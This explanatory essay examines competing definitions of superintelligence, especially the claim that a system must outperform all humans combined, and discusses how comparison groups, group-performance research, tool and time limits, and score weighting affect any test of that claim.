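# Superintelligence as more capable than all humans combined, and how such a claim could be tested

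## What superintelligence has been taken to mean

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intelligence far more capable than humans in nearly all domains. Most writers picture it as a computer system, and people have written about the idea since at least the 1960s. Many leading AI companies now say they aim to build it in the coming decade, according to the *Statement on Superintelligence* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI.

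Nobody has built such a system, and researchers disagree about how far off one is. In CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, an explainer from September 2026, the MIT professor Max Tegmark warned that "we're getting so close to being outsmarted", while Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute judged today's systems "nowhere near" the general capabilities of humans. Some of that disagreement is about evidence, but some is probably because definitions of superintelligence differ widely over the comparison group, meaning the humans the system is measured against. It might be the average person, the best individual, an organised group such as a company, or everyone.

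Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is one step below superintelligence and refers to a system roughly as capable as one person across most cognitive tasks. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* describes it as "human-equivalent AI". People who use the term often don't specify whether that human is an average adult or an experienced professional, though the choice makes a large difference.

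Evidence that a system has reached either level usually comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as 500 mathematics problems with a point for each correct final answer. Researchers use benchmarks to compare AI systems with one another and sometimes with people. The model runs inside a harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory and prompts and sets its limits. One harness may let a model run code and retry for hours, while another allows a single written answer, so a score depends on both the model and the harness.

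### Better than one person

The lowest threshold in current use comes from a bill to outlaw superintelligence that two members of the US Congress, Sanders and Casar, proposed in September 2026. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their bill, applies the word to systems whose capabilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that developers could easily modify to reach that level. Because matching human performance is enough, superintelligence in this sense begins roughly where AGI does. A separate clause covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which compares a system with people acting together, though only in a conflict.

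The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* words the first criterion more strictly, as AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields. The House and Senate versions had both gone to committee, and neither had become law. The House bill would also pause advanced AI, using a checkable threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations during training. For the ban on superintelligence, neither account gives a number or specifies which humans the AI should be compared with.

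I. J. Good, a British mathematician, had set a higher standard in 1965, in an essay on what he called the "ultraintelligent machine". Such a machine can, as quoted by CBS News, "surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever". This standard compares the machine with the best person at each activity, so it has to out-think the best chemist at chemistry and the best barrister at law. Good chose this level because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. He argued that an ultraintelligent machine could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion".

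Good's argument has a gap because teams and whole industries design advanced machines. A machine that outperforms every individual designer may still make slower progress than the industry does. Its progress depends on how many copies of it can run and how well they work together, and Good's definition covers neither.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom applied the word to any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. "Virtually all" is a little looser than I. J. Good's "all", but the definition still excludes a chess program, however strong, because chess is only one domain.

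Bostrom then distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, only much faster. The simplest example he gives is a whole brain emulation, a detailed software copy of a human brain, running on fast hardware. At a millionfold speed-up, it would do about a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system. Its members need not be exceptional, since the gain comes from their number and organisation. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind, and its thinking is vastly better in quality. Bostrom compares this difference to the gap between humans and elephants or chimpanzees, which no increase in the animals' speed or number would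 close.

The world's population has grown at least a thousandfold since the Pleistocene, and Bostrom remarked that on this basis alone present-day humanity could count as approaching collective superintelligence by the standard of that time. A definition that compares a system with all humans combined therefore compares it with a group that already somewhat resembles a collective superintelligence and becomes more capable as people acquire better tools.

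### Better than all humans

In an introductory paragraph to its October 2025 statement, the Future of Life Institute describes AI companies' goal as superintelligence that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This definition is not part of the call itself, which is for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until, among other conditions, there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and Prince Harry (Bloomberg Law, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025).

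"Outperform all humans" can mean outperforming each person individually, which is close to Good's standard, or outperforming everyone working together. A system that outperforms everyone together also outperforms each person, provided that humanity can always give a task to its best member. The reverse does not hold, since a system such as Bostrom's brain emulation could outperform each person without outperforming everyone together.

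Suppose the emulation copies a very gifted person and runs a million times faster. It would beat any individual at almost any intellectual job, if only because it could fit centuries of study into a few hours. But all eight billion people together would beat it at a job that splits into independent parts, such as checking 80 billion scanned pages for errors. Humanity would finish once each person had checked ten pages, and by then the emulation would have checked ten million, or one page in 8,000.

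On this job, 8,000 emulations would match everyone working together, so the answer depends on how many copies count as one system. People also know different things, whereas identical copies of one mind know the same things, at least at first. "Everyone working together" therefore has no definite meaning without a rule for combining people's abilities, and the institute's statement contains no such rule.

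The first reading is probably more natural in ordinary English. Saying that a girl is taller than all her classmates means that she is taller than each of them, not that her height exceeds their combined height. But Tegmark, who co-founded the institute, used the second reading when he explained the word to CBS News. He asked readers to imagine "some AI or massive cluster of AIs" that together are smarter than "all 8 billion of us", and added, "That would certainly count."

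Tegmark allows a cluster, so he puts no limit on the number of copies. He offers the case as one that certainly counts as superintelligence, but he does not claim that anything less falls short. The strict definition, on which superintelligence means a system more capable than all humans combined, turns his clear case into the minimum. The prohibition would cover a system like the lone emulation under the looser definition but not under the strict one.

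Elon Musk, chief executive of the AI company SpaceXAI, distinguishes the two readings more clearly than most by giving each its own date. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he said he expected AI "smarter than any human" by the end of 2026 or at the latest in 2027, and AI "smarter than all of humanity collectively" around 2030 or 2031, according to NDTV's *Will Have AI Smarter Than Any Human By Year End* (2026). In July he told The Economist that the second threshold was about five years away, as Куницына (2026) reported for the Russian news site Vesti in *Маск допустил, что ИИ превзойдет совокупный интеллект человечества через 5 лет*. On the same day, Ingham (2026) covered a five-year forecast by Musk in *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years*, but that headline has no "combined" or "collective" in it, which leaves unclear which threshold he meant.

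These forecasts show how people use the phrase, but they are weak evidence of when anything will happen. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of Musk's predictions, quotes some of them in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026). In April 2024, Musk expected AI smarter than any one human around the end of 2025, and AI beyond all humans in five years, which would be 2029. Marcus counts the first as a miss. The second date moved from 2029 to about 2031 between April 2024 and July 2026, so it stayed about five years away.

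Musk also changed his comparison from computing power to intelligence. In 2024 he spoke of the "total amount of sort of sentient compute", and in 2026 he spoke of being smarter. Even if people could agree on how to count computing power, having more of it than eight billion brains would not show that machines do anything better than those eight billion people.

### "Super Intelligence" as the US government's name for AI

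Since autumn 2026 the term has also been used for artificial intelligence in general, with no capability threshold. On 22 September President Donald Trump announced at the UN General Assembly that he wanted to call artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence". IBTimes UK's *'The Path To Losing All 50 States'* reports that three days earlier he had invited his followers online to choose between Superior, Extreme and Supreme Intelligence. *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) described the move as an attempt to rebrand AI with "an existing term of art". On 29 September Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which instructs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in correspondence, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents.

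In the opening section of the order, reproduced in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, Trump writes that today's frontier systems increasingly represent "a new era of Super Intelligence". Section 3 drops this claim about capability and defines the new term as whatever 15 U.S.C. § 9401(3) already covers as "artificial intelligence".

Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, a legal analysis, explains that the statute's definition covers any machine-based system that works towards goals set by people and can predict, recommend or decide things in a way that affects a real or virtual environment. The definition sets no level of performance and makes no comparison with people. A program that recommends films and a bank's fraud filter would both seem to qualify. When an agency calls something "Super Intelligence",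 the term therefore identifies a broad type of software without indicating how capable it is.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, published its topic page on AI in June 2017 and modified it on 30 September 2026, the day after the order. The page, *Super intelligence* (2017), now has that title above links to the agency's AI Risk Management Framework. Its publication date is therefore misleading about what NIST was working on in 2017.

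Trump also gave Michael Kratsios, his assistant for science and technology, until 28 November 2026 (60 days) to propose legislative language for a federal definition of "Super Intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that only Congress can change the statutory definition, and that the order does not specify whether the White House will publish the proposal. News coverage up to 4 December 2026 shows no new definition, so the old one appears to remain in force. Kratsios may have submitted a proposal privately.

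A definition that followed the order closely might not help much. The order requires the definition to reflect the capabilities in its opening section, such as amplifying human ingenuity and letting Americans achieve what was previously impossible. Many older technologies did the same, and the section specifies no comparison group.

US regulators now also use the name in routine business. The Food and Drug Administration adopted it for public communications on 16 November and said this created no new obligations for companies, according to IBTimes UK. On 3 December, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, published a statement on the responsible use of super intelligence in financial reporting, according to Newsroom America's *SEC Chief Accountant Kurt Hohl Addresses Responsible Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

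Trump has announced that the SEC will soon make the term "super intelligence" mandatory. The commission did not immediately provide details, and The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026) notes that a binding requirement would probably need formal rulemaking and could face a First Amendment challenge. According to the same report, Musk corrected himself from "AI" to "SI" at a White House event. If he continues to do this, his forecasts will be harder to interpret, because "SI" could mean the chatbot his company sells now or the system he expects around 2031.

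## Four ways to combine the abilities of all humans

There are at least four ways to combine people's abilities. One could add up everything people produce, take the best person at each task, take the best group that anyone could organise from the world's population, or take humanity as it is, with its institutions, conflicts and duplicated work. Musk's phrase "all of humanity collectively" doesn't specify which of these he means, and neither does Tegmark's "all 8 billion of us".

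AI Impacts (2022), a research project on the future of AI, used the best person at each task in its case that superhuman AI is possible. The human population shows that a system with all human skills can exist, because it contains the most proficient person at any task. One brain would not be enough to show this, since no single brain performs as well as every other brain at everything. For each task, AI Impacts counts only the cost of the labour of the person who does it, and leaves out the cost of maintaining the rest of the human race. Including that cost would heavily favour machines, since a program that drafts contracts would be compared with a lawyer whose cost included supporting everyone else.

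Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) chose the best possible group in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report. They require a superintelligence to exceed large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks. They define a collective's performance as the best that a large, well-coordinated group drawn from the entire human population could hypothetically achieve, either through its best individual, where collaboration doesn't help, or through a group of the ideal size. As a minimum, they picture tens of thousands of experts, about as many as in a research field or a large corporation, working on a single problem with fixed tools and a fixed deadline. On tasks that need many people, that group could do far less than all eight billion people working at once.

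### Three types of group task

Psychologists who study small groups have a similar problem with baselines. If one person pulls 100 kg and four people together pull 105 kg, the group has beaten the individual but still done poorly, because four people should pull about 400 kg. But nobody would expect the same four people to climb a mountain four times as fast as one, so the right baseline depends on the task.

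The psychologist Steiner (1966), in *Models for inferring relationships between group size and potential group productivity*, distinguished what a group could achieve, given its task and its members, from what it actually achieves. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck (2012), in *Group Performance and Leadership*, describe three of his task types. In an additive task, such as hauling a weight, the members' contributions add up. In a disjunctive task, such as solving a puzzle, one successful member is enough. In a conjunctive task, every member has to succeed, so the result depends on the weakest one, as when a roped party of climbers moves at the pace of its slowest member.

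| Task type | What the group could achieve, if its members' separate results are x₁ to xₙ | Chance that the group succeeds, if each of n members independently succeeds with chance p |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ | Not a single chance; the group can expect np successes |
| Disjunctive | The largest of x₁ to xₙ | 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ |
| Conjunctive | The smallest of x₁ to xₙ | pⁿ |

Most large projects mix these types. A vaccine needs one good design, then many filled vials, then a delivery chain in which every step works.

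The additive case is the easiest for a machine to win. Suppose, using invented numbers, that all 8 billion people work 2,000 hours a year, roughly a full-time job. Together they work 8 × 10⁹ × 2,000 = 1.6 × 10¹³ hours, which overstates the human total because it counts babies and pensioners as full-time workers. Suppose also that 100 million AI instances, meaning copies of a model that run at the same time, each work at 20 times human speed for 8,000 of the year's 8,760 hours. Together they do 10⁸ × 20 × 8,000 = 1.6 × 10¹³ human-equivalent hours of work.

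The total hours are equal, but no instance has to solve a problem that a person could not. The comparison also assumes that an instance does as much in an hour as a person would, to the same standard. That may be true for transcribing recordings but not for negotiating a lease, so equal hours support a claim about transcription, not about work in general.

A company could pass this threshold by buying computers, without improving its model. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines better hardware, higher spending and more efficient algorithms, has grown about tenfold a year. Ten more years at that rate would multiply it by 10 billion. For every instance that can run today, 10 billion could then hypothetically run, which is more than the number of people alive.

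In a disjunctive task, each extra member is another chance to succeed. If each person independently succeeds with probability p, the probability that at least one of n people succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 50%, this probability is 75% for two people and 87.5% for three, and adding a twenty-first person makes almost no difference.

If a problem is so hard that each person has a one-in-a-billion chance of solving it, a thousand people have a chance of about one in a million, while 8 billion people have a chance of about 99.97%. A population can therefore be almost certain to solve a problem that no particular member could expect to solve. If each person's chance is a hundred times smaller, the chance for 8 billion people falls to about 8%.

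This formula fails when solvers make the same mistakes. Suppose a model gets one attempt at each problem in a hard set and solves 1% of them. If it has a 1% chance on every problem and its errors vary randomly from attempt to attempt, 1,000 copies would have a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ chance, or about 99.996%, of solving any given problem. But if it solves the same 1% of problems every time and never solves the rest, even a billion copies would solve only 1% of the set.

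The score on a single attempt is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart. Copies of one model share the same training, so their errors should be more alike than those of a thousand strangers. Their errors aren't identical, because models usually choose their words partly at random and different copies can receive different instructions. People share mistakes too, because they learned from the same textbooks. The overlap in errors needs to be measured in each case, and anyone who multiplies attempts without measuring it will probably overestimate what the copies can do.

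The formula also assumes that somebody recognises the right answer. Some answers are obviously right once stated, which psychologists call a eureka effect, but many are not. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck describe a 1954 experiment by Torrance with three-person US Air Force crews of a pilot, a navigator and a gunner. Crews failed to choose the correct solution in one case out of ten when the pilot had found it before the discussion, but in a third of cases when the gunner, who had the lowest status, had found it.

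Conjunctive tasks, in which every member must succeed, get harder as a group grows. If each of 1,000 people has an independent 99% chance of doing their part correctly, the chance that they all do is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. A thousand copies of one model that always succeed or fail together would still have a 99% chance. Their similarity could therefore make them good at work that a single mistake would ruin, even though it makes them poor at searching for an unusual idea.

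Something similar happens in large organisations. The National Academies' *Organizational Linkages* (1994) explains that a more productive body shop in a car assembly plant may not raise the plant's output unless all the other stages speed up as well. Groups can reduce the problem when they can divide the task. For example, the best climbers can go first and fix ropes for the others. Likewise, much of what firms and professions do is try to give each part of a job to someone who can do it.

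### Which comparison group sets the highest bar

Given the same tools and time, the best group that could be organised would do at least as well on every task as the other three combinations. It could consist of only the best individual, or it could copy the way humanity is organised now. On tasks where individual results add up, it could have everyone work separately and pool the results, which would at least match the sum of what individuals can do.

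The lowest bar depends on the task. On additive tasks it is the best person, by a wide margin, because the world's fastest typist types less than a million slow typists do together. The best person is also the lowest bar on projects with too many specialised parts for one mind, such as designing an airliner. But on a problem that one able person can solve alone, humanity as it is may do worse than its best member, because the right person may never hear of the problem, or may solve it and then fail to persuade others, like Torrance's gunners. Humanity also does worse than its best member on conjunctive tasks in which anyone can spoil the result.

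The total can't be placed in this ranking for tasks where people's results can't be added together. A million failed attempts at a proof don't produce a proof, so on such a problem the total measures only effort. The 100 million clerks could match humanity's total output without meeting I. J. Good's best-person standard on any task.

A system could also outperform humanity as it is, without being cleverer than people, by wasting less effort. If twenty laboratories each run the same failed experiment because none of them published the failure, a system of ordinary ability with shared records would run it only once. That advantage would be useful, but it comes from record-keeping, and people could eliminate it by keeping better records.

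The best possible group has the opposite drawback in that nobody has ever observed it. A researcher can look up what humanity has achieved and, with some searching, find the best living chess player, but can only guess what eight billion people could achieve under ideal organisation.

Genewein and colleagues considered another definition that avoids part of this guesswork. Under their "human obsolescence" definition, a system is superintelligent once it performs virtually as well alone as it does working with a large group of humans. They consider this definition more demanding, possibly by a lot, because people who work with a powerful AI can do far more than people without one. They decided against it, partly because the name could mislead people. Even if humans could add no further thinking, somebody would still have to use the system to produce things that humans find worthwhile.

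### What happens when people work together

A group might do better than its best member, and there is a compact way to state when it does. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, a study of whether large societies of AI agents show collective intelligence, use this condition:

g(f₁, …, fₙ, I) > max fᵢ

Here fᵢ is what member i achieves alone, I is the pattern of interaction (who reads and answers whom), and g is what the group achieves. The inequality is strict, so a group that only picks its best member's answer doesn't satisfy it. Li and colleagues point out that n agents that never read one another's work are equivalent to n independent agents, however capable each one is.

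Groups can easily appear to meet this condition when they don't. In an experiment from the early 1930s, Shaw gave three logic puzzles to 21 people working alone and to five groups of four. The groups solved far more of them, and Shaw credited the discussion. Lorge and Solomon (1955), in *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*, asked how much better the groups should have done simply by having four members. Three of the 21 individuals (14%) solved a puzzle about ferrying three jealous husbands and their wives across a river, so the disjunctive formula gives a group of four a 46% chance. Three of the five groups (60%) solved it, but with so few groups the difference could easily be luck. Hoppe, in *Individual and Group Memorization and Problem-Solving*, later used the same model as a baseline for judging whether interaction had helped a group at all.

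The formula didn't fit one of Shaw's puzzles, in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river without the cannibals outnumbering the missionaries at any point. None of the 21 individuals solved it, so the formula predicts that no group would, but three of the five groups did. Lorge and Solomon suggested that a puzzle may have stages, and that a group succeeds if each stage can be solved by some member, even when no member can solve them all.

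Lorge and Solomon worked this out for the jealous husbands puzzle. If 15% of people can do both stages, 15% only the first, 15% only the second and 55% neither, groups of four would succeed 61% of the time, close to the 60% that Shaw observed. Lorge and Solomon picked the percentages to match the result, so this isn't a test of the idea. But it does show how people might solve a problem that none of them could solve alone, merely by pooling what they can already do. Large scientific and engineering projects presumably depend on this all the time.

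Working together can also make people less productive. In Steiner's formula, actual productivity equals potential productivity minus the losses due to faulty process. Later psychologists added a term for gains. The oldest evidence of such losses comes from rope-pulling. *The Ringelmann effect* (Ingham et al., 1974) cites a summary of experiments by Ringelmann in which people in groups of eight pulled at 49% of their average individual ability. In Ingham and colleagues' own experiment, performance dropped when a second and a third person joined, but a fourth, fifth and sixth made no significant further difference.

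Mental work shows losses as well. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck review experiments in which people brainstormed either together or in separate rooms, with the experimenter merging the separate lists and removing repeats. The people in separate rooms nearly always produced more ideas, and the ideas of those who met were no better on average. The main reason is that only one person can speak at a time. *Collective Versus Individual Induction* compared four-person groups with four people working independently. The groups found correct rules only about as often as the second-best of the four individuals, but they matched the best individual at rejecting bad ideas.

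Groups are also bad at combining what their members separately know. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck give the example of a three-person committee choosing among three job candidates. Everyone on the committee knows the best candidate's weaknesses, but each of her strengths is known to only one member, so they have to combine their information to see that she is the best. Most groups in such experiments choose the wrong candidate, because people discuss what they all know already and defend the preference they came in with. A group should be able to beat its best member on this kind of task, so these failures are a reason not to assume that eight billion people would automatically pool their knowledge.

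In *Group size*, Jorgensen (1973) had students answer eight multiple-choice questions alone and then in units of one, two, three, five or seven. He expected these losses to grow with group size, but they stayed fairly constant while scores rose, apparently because the larger groups changed how they worked. Results from groups of up to seven students are weak evidence about whether such losses would ruin a group of eight billion. The number of possible pairs rises from 21 among seven people to about 3 × 10¹⁹ among eight billion, but markets, firms and scientific journals exist partly so that most of those pairs never have to talk. Laboratory experiments with strangers leave such institutions out.

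*Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010) reports two studies, with 699 people, of whether some groups are generally more capable than others. Individuals who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a single statistical factor usually accounts for 30% to 50% of the variation in their scores. Woolley and colleagues looked for a similar factor in groups.

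In the first study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgments and negotiations over limited resources. One factor accounted for 43% of the variation in the groups' scores, and the next for 18%. Each group also played checkers against a computer, and the groups' scores on the main factor had a correlation of 0.52 with how well they played, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. In the second study, with 152 groups of two to five people, the main factor accounted for 44% of the variation.

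The members' own intelligence mattered surprisingly little. Across the two studies, a group's score on the factor correlated at only 0.15 with its members' average intelligence and 0.19 with that of its highest-scoring member. It correlated somewhat more strongly, at 0.26, with members' ability to read emotions from photographs of eyes. Groups in which a few people did most of the talking tended to do worse. Groups with more women did better, mostly because the women scored higher on the emotion-reading test.

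If these results hold up, ranking the world's population on intelligence and taking the top few thousand wouldn't produce the best possible group. Still, the correlations are modest, and they come from small groups that researchers put together for an afternoon. The factor ranks groups against one another, so it doesn't measure whether a group beats its best member.

Other researchers have questioned whether the factor exists. Crede and Howardson re-examined the idea in *The Structure of Group Task Performance* (2017). Woolley, Kim and Malone, who replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* (2018), summarise their objection as a lack of sufficient evidence. Barlow, in *Collective intelligence is not necessarily present in virtual groups*, studied people collaborating online and concluded that performance depends mainly on what the task requires and how the group communicates.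 In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (2025), Kommol, Riedl and Woolley pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for a hierarchical model with three factors, namely collective memory, attention and reasoning. So even researchers who accept collective intelligence as a measurable trait now divide it into parts, and a group could be strong in one and weak in another.

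### Whether individuals are the right unit at all

All four ways of combining people begin with individuals and then add them up, select among them or organise them. A February 2026 article in The Conversation objects to that starting point, arguing that human intelligence is social and collective to begin with. In its account, advanced ideas come from shared language, cooperation and learning passed between generations, and scientific discovery depends on shared methods, peer review and institutions. The article therefore calls it a "category error" to compare AI with a person who writes an essay or sits an exam.

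A physicist taking an exam alone uses algebra, calculus and a system of units that she didn't invent, and without them she would hardly get past the first question. Her score therefore reflects centuries of other people's work as well as her own ability. The exam also removes most of what she would normally rely on, including her colleagues, her library and the option of returning to the problem next month, so a system that outscores her has only beaten what she can do without that support.

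This is a reason to compare AI with organised groups as well as individuals, rather than to give up comparing. If a firm and a freelancer each translate the same book, a reader can judge which translation is better without a theory of where intelligence resides. The article also relies on studies in which groups outperform their most capable members when they have diverse perspectives, communication and coordination. The failures of the hiring committees show that this result depends heavily on those conditions.

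The main reply to the article is that AI systems inherit much of the same knowledge. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they acquire algebra, calculus and units as a student does, but in far more fields than any one student could study. Genewein and colleagues note that today's systems can already memorise large parts of the internet. Training on human data also seems to produce models that can reason with human abstractions, although Genewein and colleagues leave open whether this makes up for any weakness in forming such abstractions independently. Computers can also copy a system's memory exactly, whereas people have to put what they've learned into speech or writing, which others may misunderstand.

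Text captures only part of what humans can do. According to The Conversation, about 80% of online content is in ten languages, and only a few hundred of the more than 7,000 languages people speak consistently appear on the internet. People also often write little about craft skills and local knowledge in any language. And learning from text how peer review works does not give a model any reviewers, although it can submit its work to existing ones, as people do.

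The article goes too far when it claims that AI systems process information in isolation and do not cooperate. Li and colleagues list several systems in which AI agents with assigned roles write software or solve problems together, although the agents they studied on an open platform rarely built on one another's posts.

Inherited knowledge complicates the strict definition. When a model answers a question from what it learned in training, some people already knew the answer. The model may recall such answers faster and in more fields than any individual could, which counts towards beating each person separately. But the best group that could be organised would include the people who wrote its training sources, so the model has only matched the group on that question.

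## The tasks, tools and time allowed in the comparison

Besides a rule for combining people, the comparison needs to specify what tools the group may use and how long it may work. Eight billion people with slide rules and a weekend would be much easier to outperform than the same people with supercomputers and a century. Genewein and colleagues have probably made the most explicit attempt to specify these details. At a minimum, their superintelligence reliably outperforms hypothetical groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, using the technology and textbooks available in 2010. It also finishes sooner, "say by a factor of 10 or more", which would give it about a year.

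They offer these numbers as an illustration, since they see intelligence as a continuum on which exact thresholds matter little. Each condition still rules out a way the comparison could go wrong.

### Experts with the technology of 2010

People become more capable as their tools improve, so a standard of "whatever humans can do" keeps rising. If people may use any tool, no system could ever exceed that standard. Suppose a company builds a system that designs better batteries than any group of chemists. The chemists could rent the system, ask it for a battery and submit the result as their own, so they would do at least as well as the system however capable it became. If nobody had built the system yet, they could build it first and then use it.

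Fixing the technology at 2010 rules out renting a system. The ten-year limit is meant to rule out building one, since a group with unlimited time could start from 2010 technology, reinvent everything that followed and eventually build a superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues judge that tens of thousands of experts could not do this in ten years. The decade after 2010 is some evidence for that, because AI researchers worked through all of it without building a superintelligence. But unlike the imagined experts, they weren't one coordinated group with a single aim.

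The human experts in the comparison are well coordinated, so the system can't win just because people quarrel or repeat one another's failed experiments. They all work on one problem, so it can't win on a rare disease just because only fifty researchers study it. There are as many of them as in a whole research field, so outperforming one genius is not enough. The system must win "reliably", so a lucky guess doesn't count. It must also win on virtually all tasks, which rules out AlphaGo and AlphaFold, since they surpass people at the board game Go and at predicting the shapes of proteins but do little else.

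The speed requirement rules out narrow wins, but no system could meet it on every task. A trial of whether a drug keeps patients alive for ten years takes ten years, whoever runs it, unless someone can simulate the patients accurately. Genewein and colleagues list this among the limits on any superintelligence, so such tasks are presumably among the exceptions that "virtually all" allows.

The comparison limits the experts to the tools of 2010 but doesn't limit the system's tools. A model trained in 2026 has learned from sixteen years of research that the experts haven't seen. If it may also run AlphaFold, which did not exist in 2010, it will easily beat them at predicting protein structures, but much of the credit will belong to the people who built AlphaFold. Testing how well the system thinks would therefore require restricting it to the research and tools available in 2010 as well. That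 restriction may not matter to someone who only wants to know what the system can accomplish.

Genewein and colleagues also let millions of instances working in parallel count as a single superintelligence, so its owner's budget affects the result, as with Tegmark's cluster.

On some tasks, matching thirty thousand experts working for ten years is a far lower standard than matching all humans combined. The experts supply 300,000 person-years, and the world's 8 billion people live through that much time in about 20 minutes. On a job where everyone's work adds up, such as checking scanned pages, a system could outperform the experts and still fall far short of humanity. The two standards may be nearly the same for a problem in advanced mathematics, because most of the 8 billion couldn't contribute.

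### A system that people cannot improve

Genewein and colleagues rejected an alternative definition, "human obsolescence", under which a system qualifies once a large group of people can add virtually nothing to its performance. This definition needs no cut-off date, because the people have the superintelligence from the start and so gain nothing by building it first.

A system that meets this standard does as well alone as it does with people. It therefore at least roughly matches the group working without it, because people who have the system can ignore it and so should do no worse than they would alone.

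A system can outperform people without making them obsolete. Suppose a program contains 1,000 bugs. A system finds 900 of them, and a team of engineers finds 300, including 50 that the system missed. Together they find 950, which is more than the system finds alone.

On some tasks, though, the obsolescence bar is easier to meet than the bar of outperforming people. A program that plays noughts and crosses perfectly gains nothing from human help, but it doesn't outperform people, because they can also play perfectly.

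| Bar | People | Their tools | Their time | What the system must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genewein and colleagues' definition | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts | Those of 2010 | Ten years | Do better on virtually all tasks, in about a tenth of the time |
| "Human obsolescence" | A large group | The system itself | Not stated | Do virtually as well without the people as with them |
| All humans combined | All 8 billion | Not stated | Not stated | Do better |

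Human obsolescence has the practical advantage that researchers could partly test it by giving the same tasks to the system alone and to the system with human helpers, whereas nobody can assemble experts who have forgotten everything since 2010. But helpers who add nothing may have organised themselves badly, so researchers would learn little from a few such trials about the other ways people could help.

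### Beating humanity on average or on every task

A system could beat humanity on average across tasks or on every task. The distinction matters because AI systems tend to have a jagged profile, far above human level on some tasks and below it on others. Genewein and colleagues expect that the first system to reach median human level on most cognitive tasks will already be superhuman on many of them.

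If humanity's performance is set at 100 in each of ten domains, a system might score 150 in eight of them and 60 in the other two. With equal weights, its average is (8 × 150 + 2 × 60) / 10 = 132, well above humanity's. If the two weak domains carry 70% of the weight, its average is 0.3 × 150 + 0.7 × 60 = 87, which is below humanity's. The average drops below 100 once those two domains carry more than about 56% of the weight. If the system must instead match or beat humanity on every task, it fails whatever the weights are, because it scores below 100 in two domains.

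The scores don't determine which weights are right. Even with equal weights, a tester can raise a system's average by splitting a domain where it does well, such as programming, into five languages and counting each one separately.

The scores also depend on what is counted. Suppose a system makes two errors in 1,000 answers and people make three. If errors are counted, people make 50% more than the system, which might justify giving the system a score of 150. If correct answers are counted, the system has 998 and people have 997, which gives the system a score of 100.1. The system does better on both scales, so a task-by-task comparison gives the same result, but the average score changes a great deal.

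A system that beats humanity in every domain has an average above 100 however the domains are weighted. But if a system loses in even one domain, putting nearly all the weight on that domain brings its average below 100.

It is also much harder to achieve. If all ten scores in the example grew at the same rate, the eight strong ones would reach 250 by the time the two weak ones reached 100. A longer list of tasks is also more likely to include one that somebody does better than the system. For example, a woman will probably always remember her own wedding better than a machine can reconstruct it. Most definitions therefore require only "virtually all" tasks, so somebody has to decide which exceptions are harmless. The wedding exception is harmless, but an exception for obtaining building permits may not be, because even a well-designed bridge can't be built without the permits it needs.

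*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) proposes rating a system from 0 to 1 on up to ten abilities, such as planning and memory, and combining the ratings with a weighted geometric mean. This mean multiplies the ratings together, so a zero on any one makes the total zero. Lesser weaknesses reduce the total only mildly. In the ten-domain example, a geometric mean with equal weights gives 125, compared with 132 for the ordinary average.

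Chojecki's level for superintelligence, AAI-5, adds the condition that a system must beat groups of experts in every family of tasks by a set number of standard errors. He suggests two. The system must also meet thresholds for self-improvement, coordination and cost. The standard error measures the uncertainty in the system's average lead, and it shrinks as testers add tasks. If a system leads by half a point on average, and the lead varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 10 points, its margin is 0.25 standard errors on 25 tasks but 5 on 10,000. The condition can therefore show that a lead is real, but a system with a very small lead could meet it if tested on enough tasks.

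### The Legg-Hutter score

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who later co-wrote the DeepMind report, proposed a general rule for the weights in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They describe intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and express it as a weighted sum over all environments that a computer program can generate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, meaning anything that chooses its next action on the basis of what has happened so far. It can be a program or a person at a keyboard.
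- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. Σ means adding up the results for every such environment.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter allow only environments in which the total never exceeds 1.
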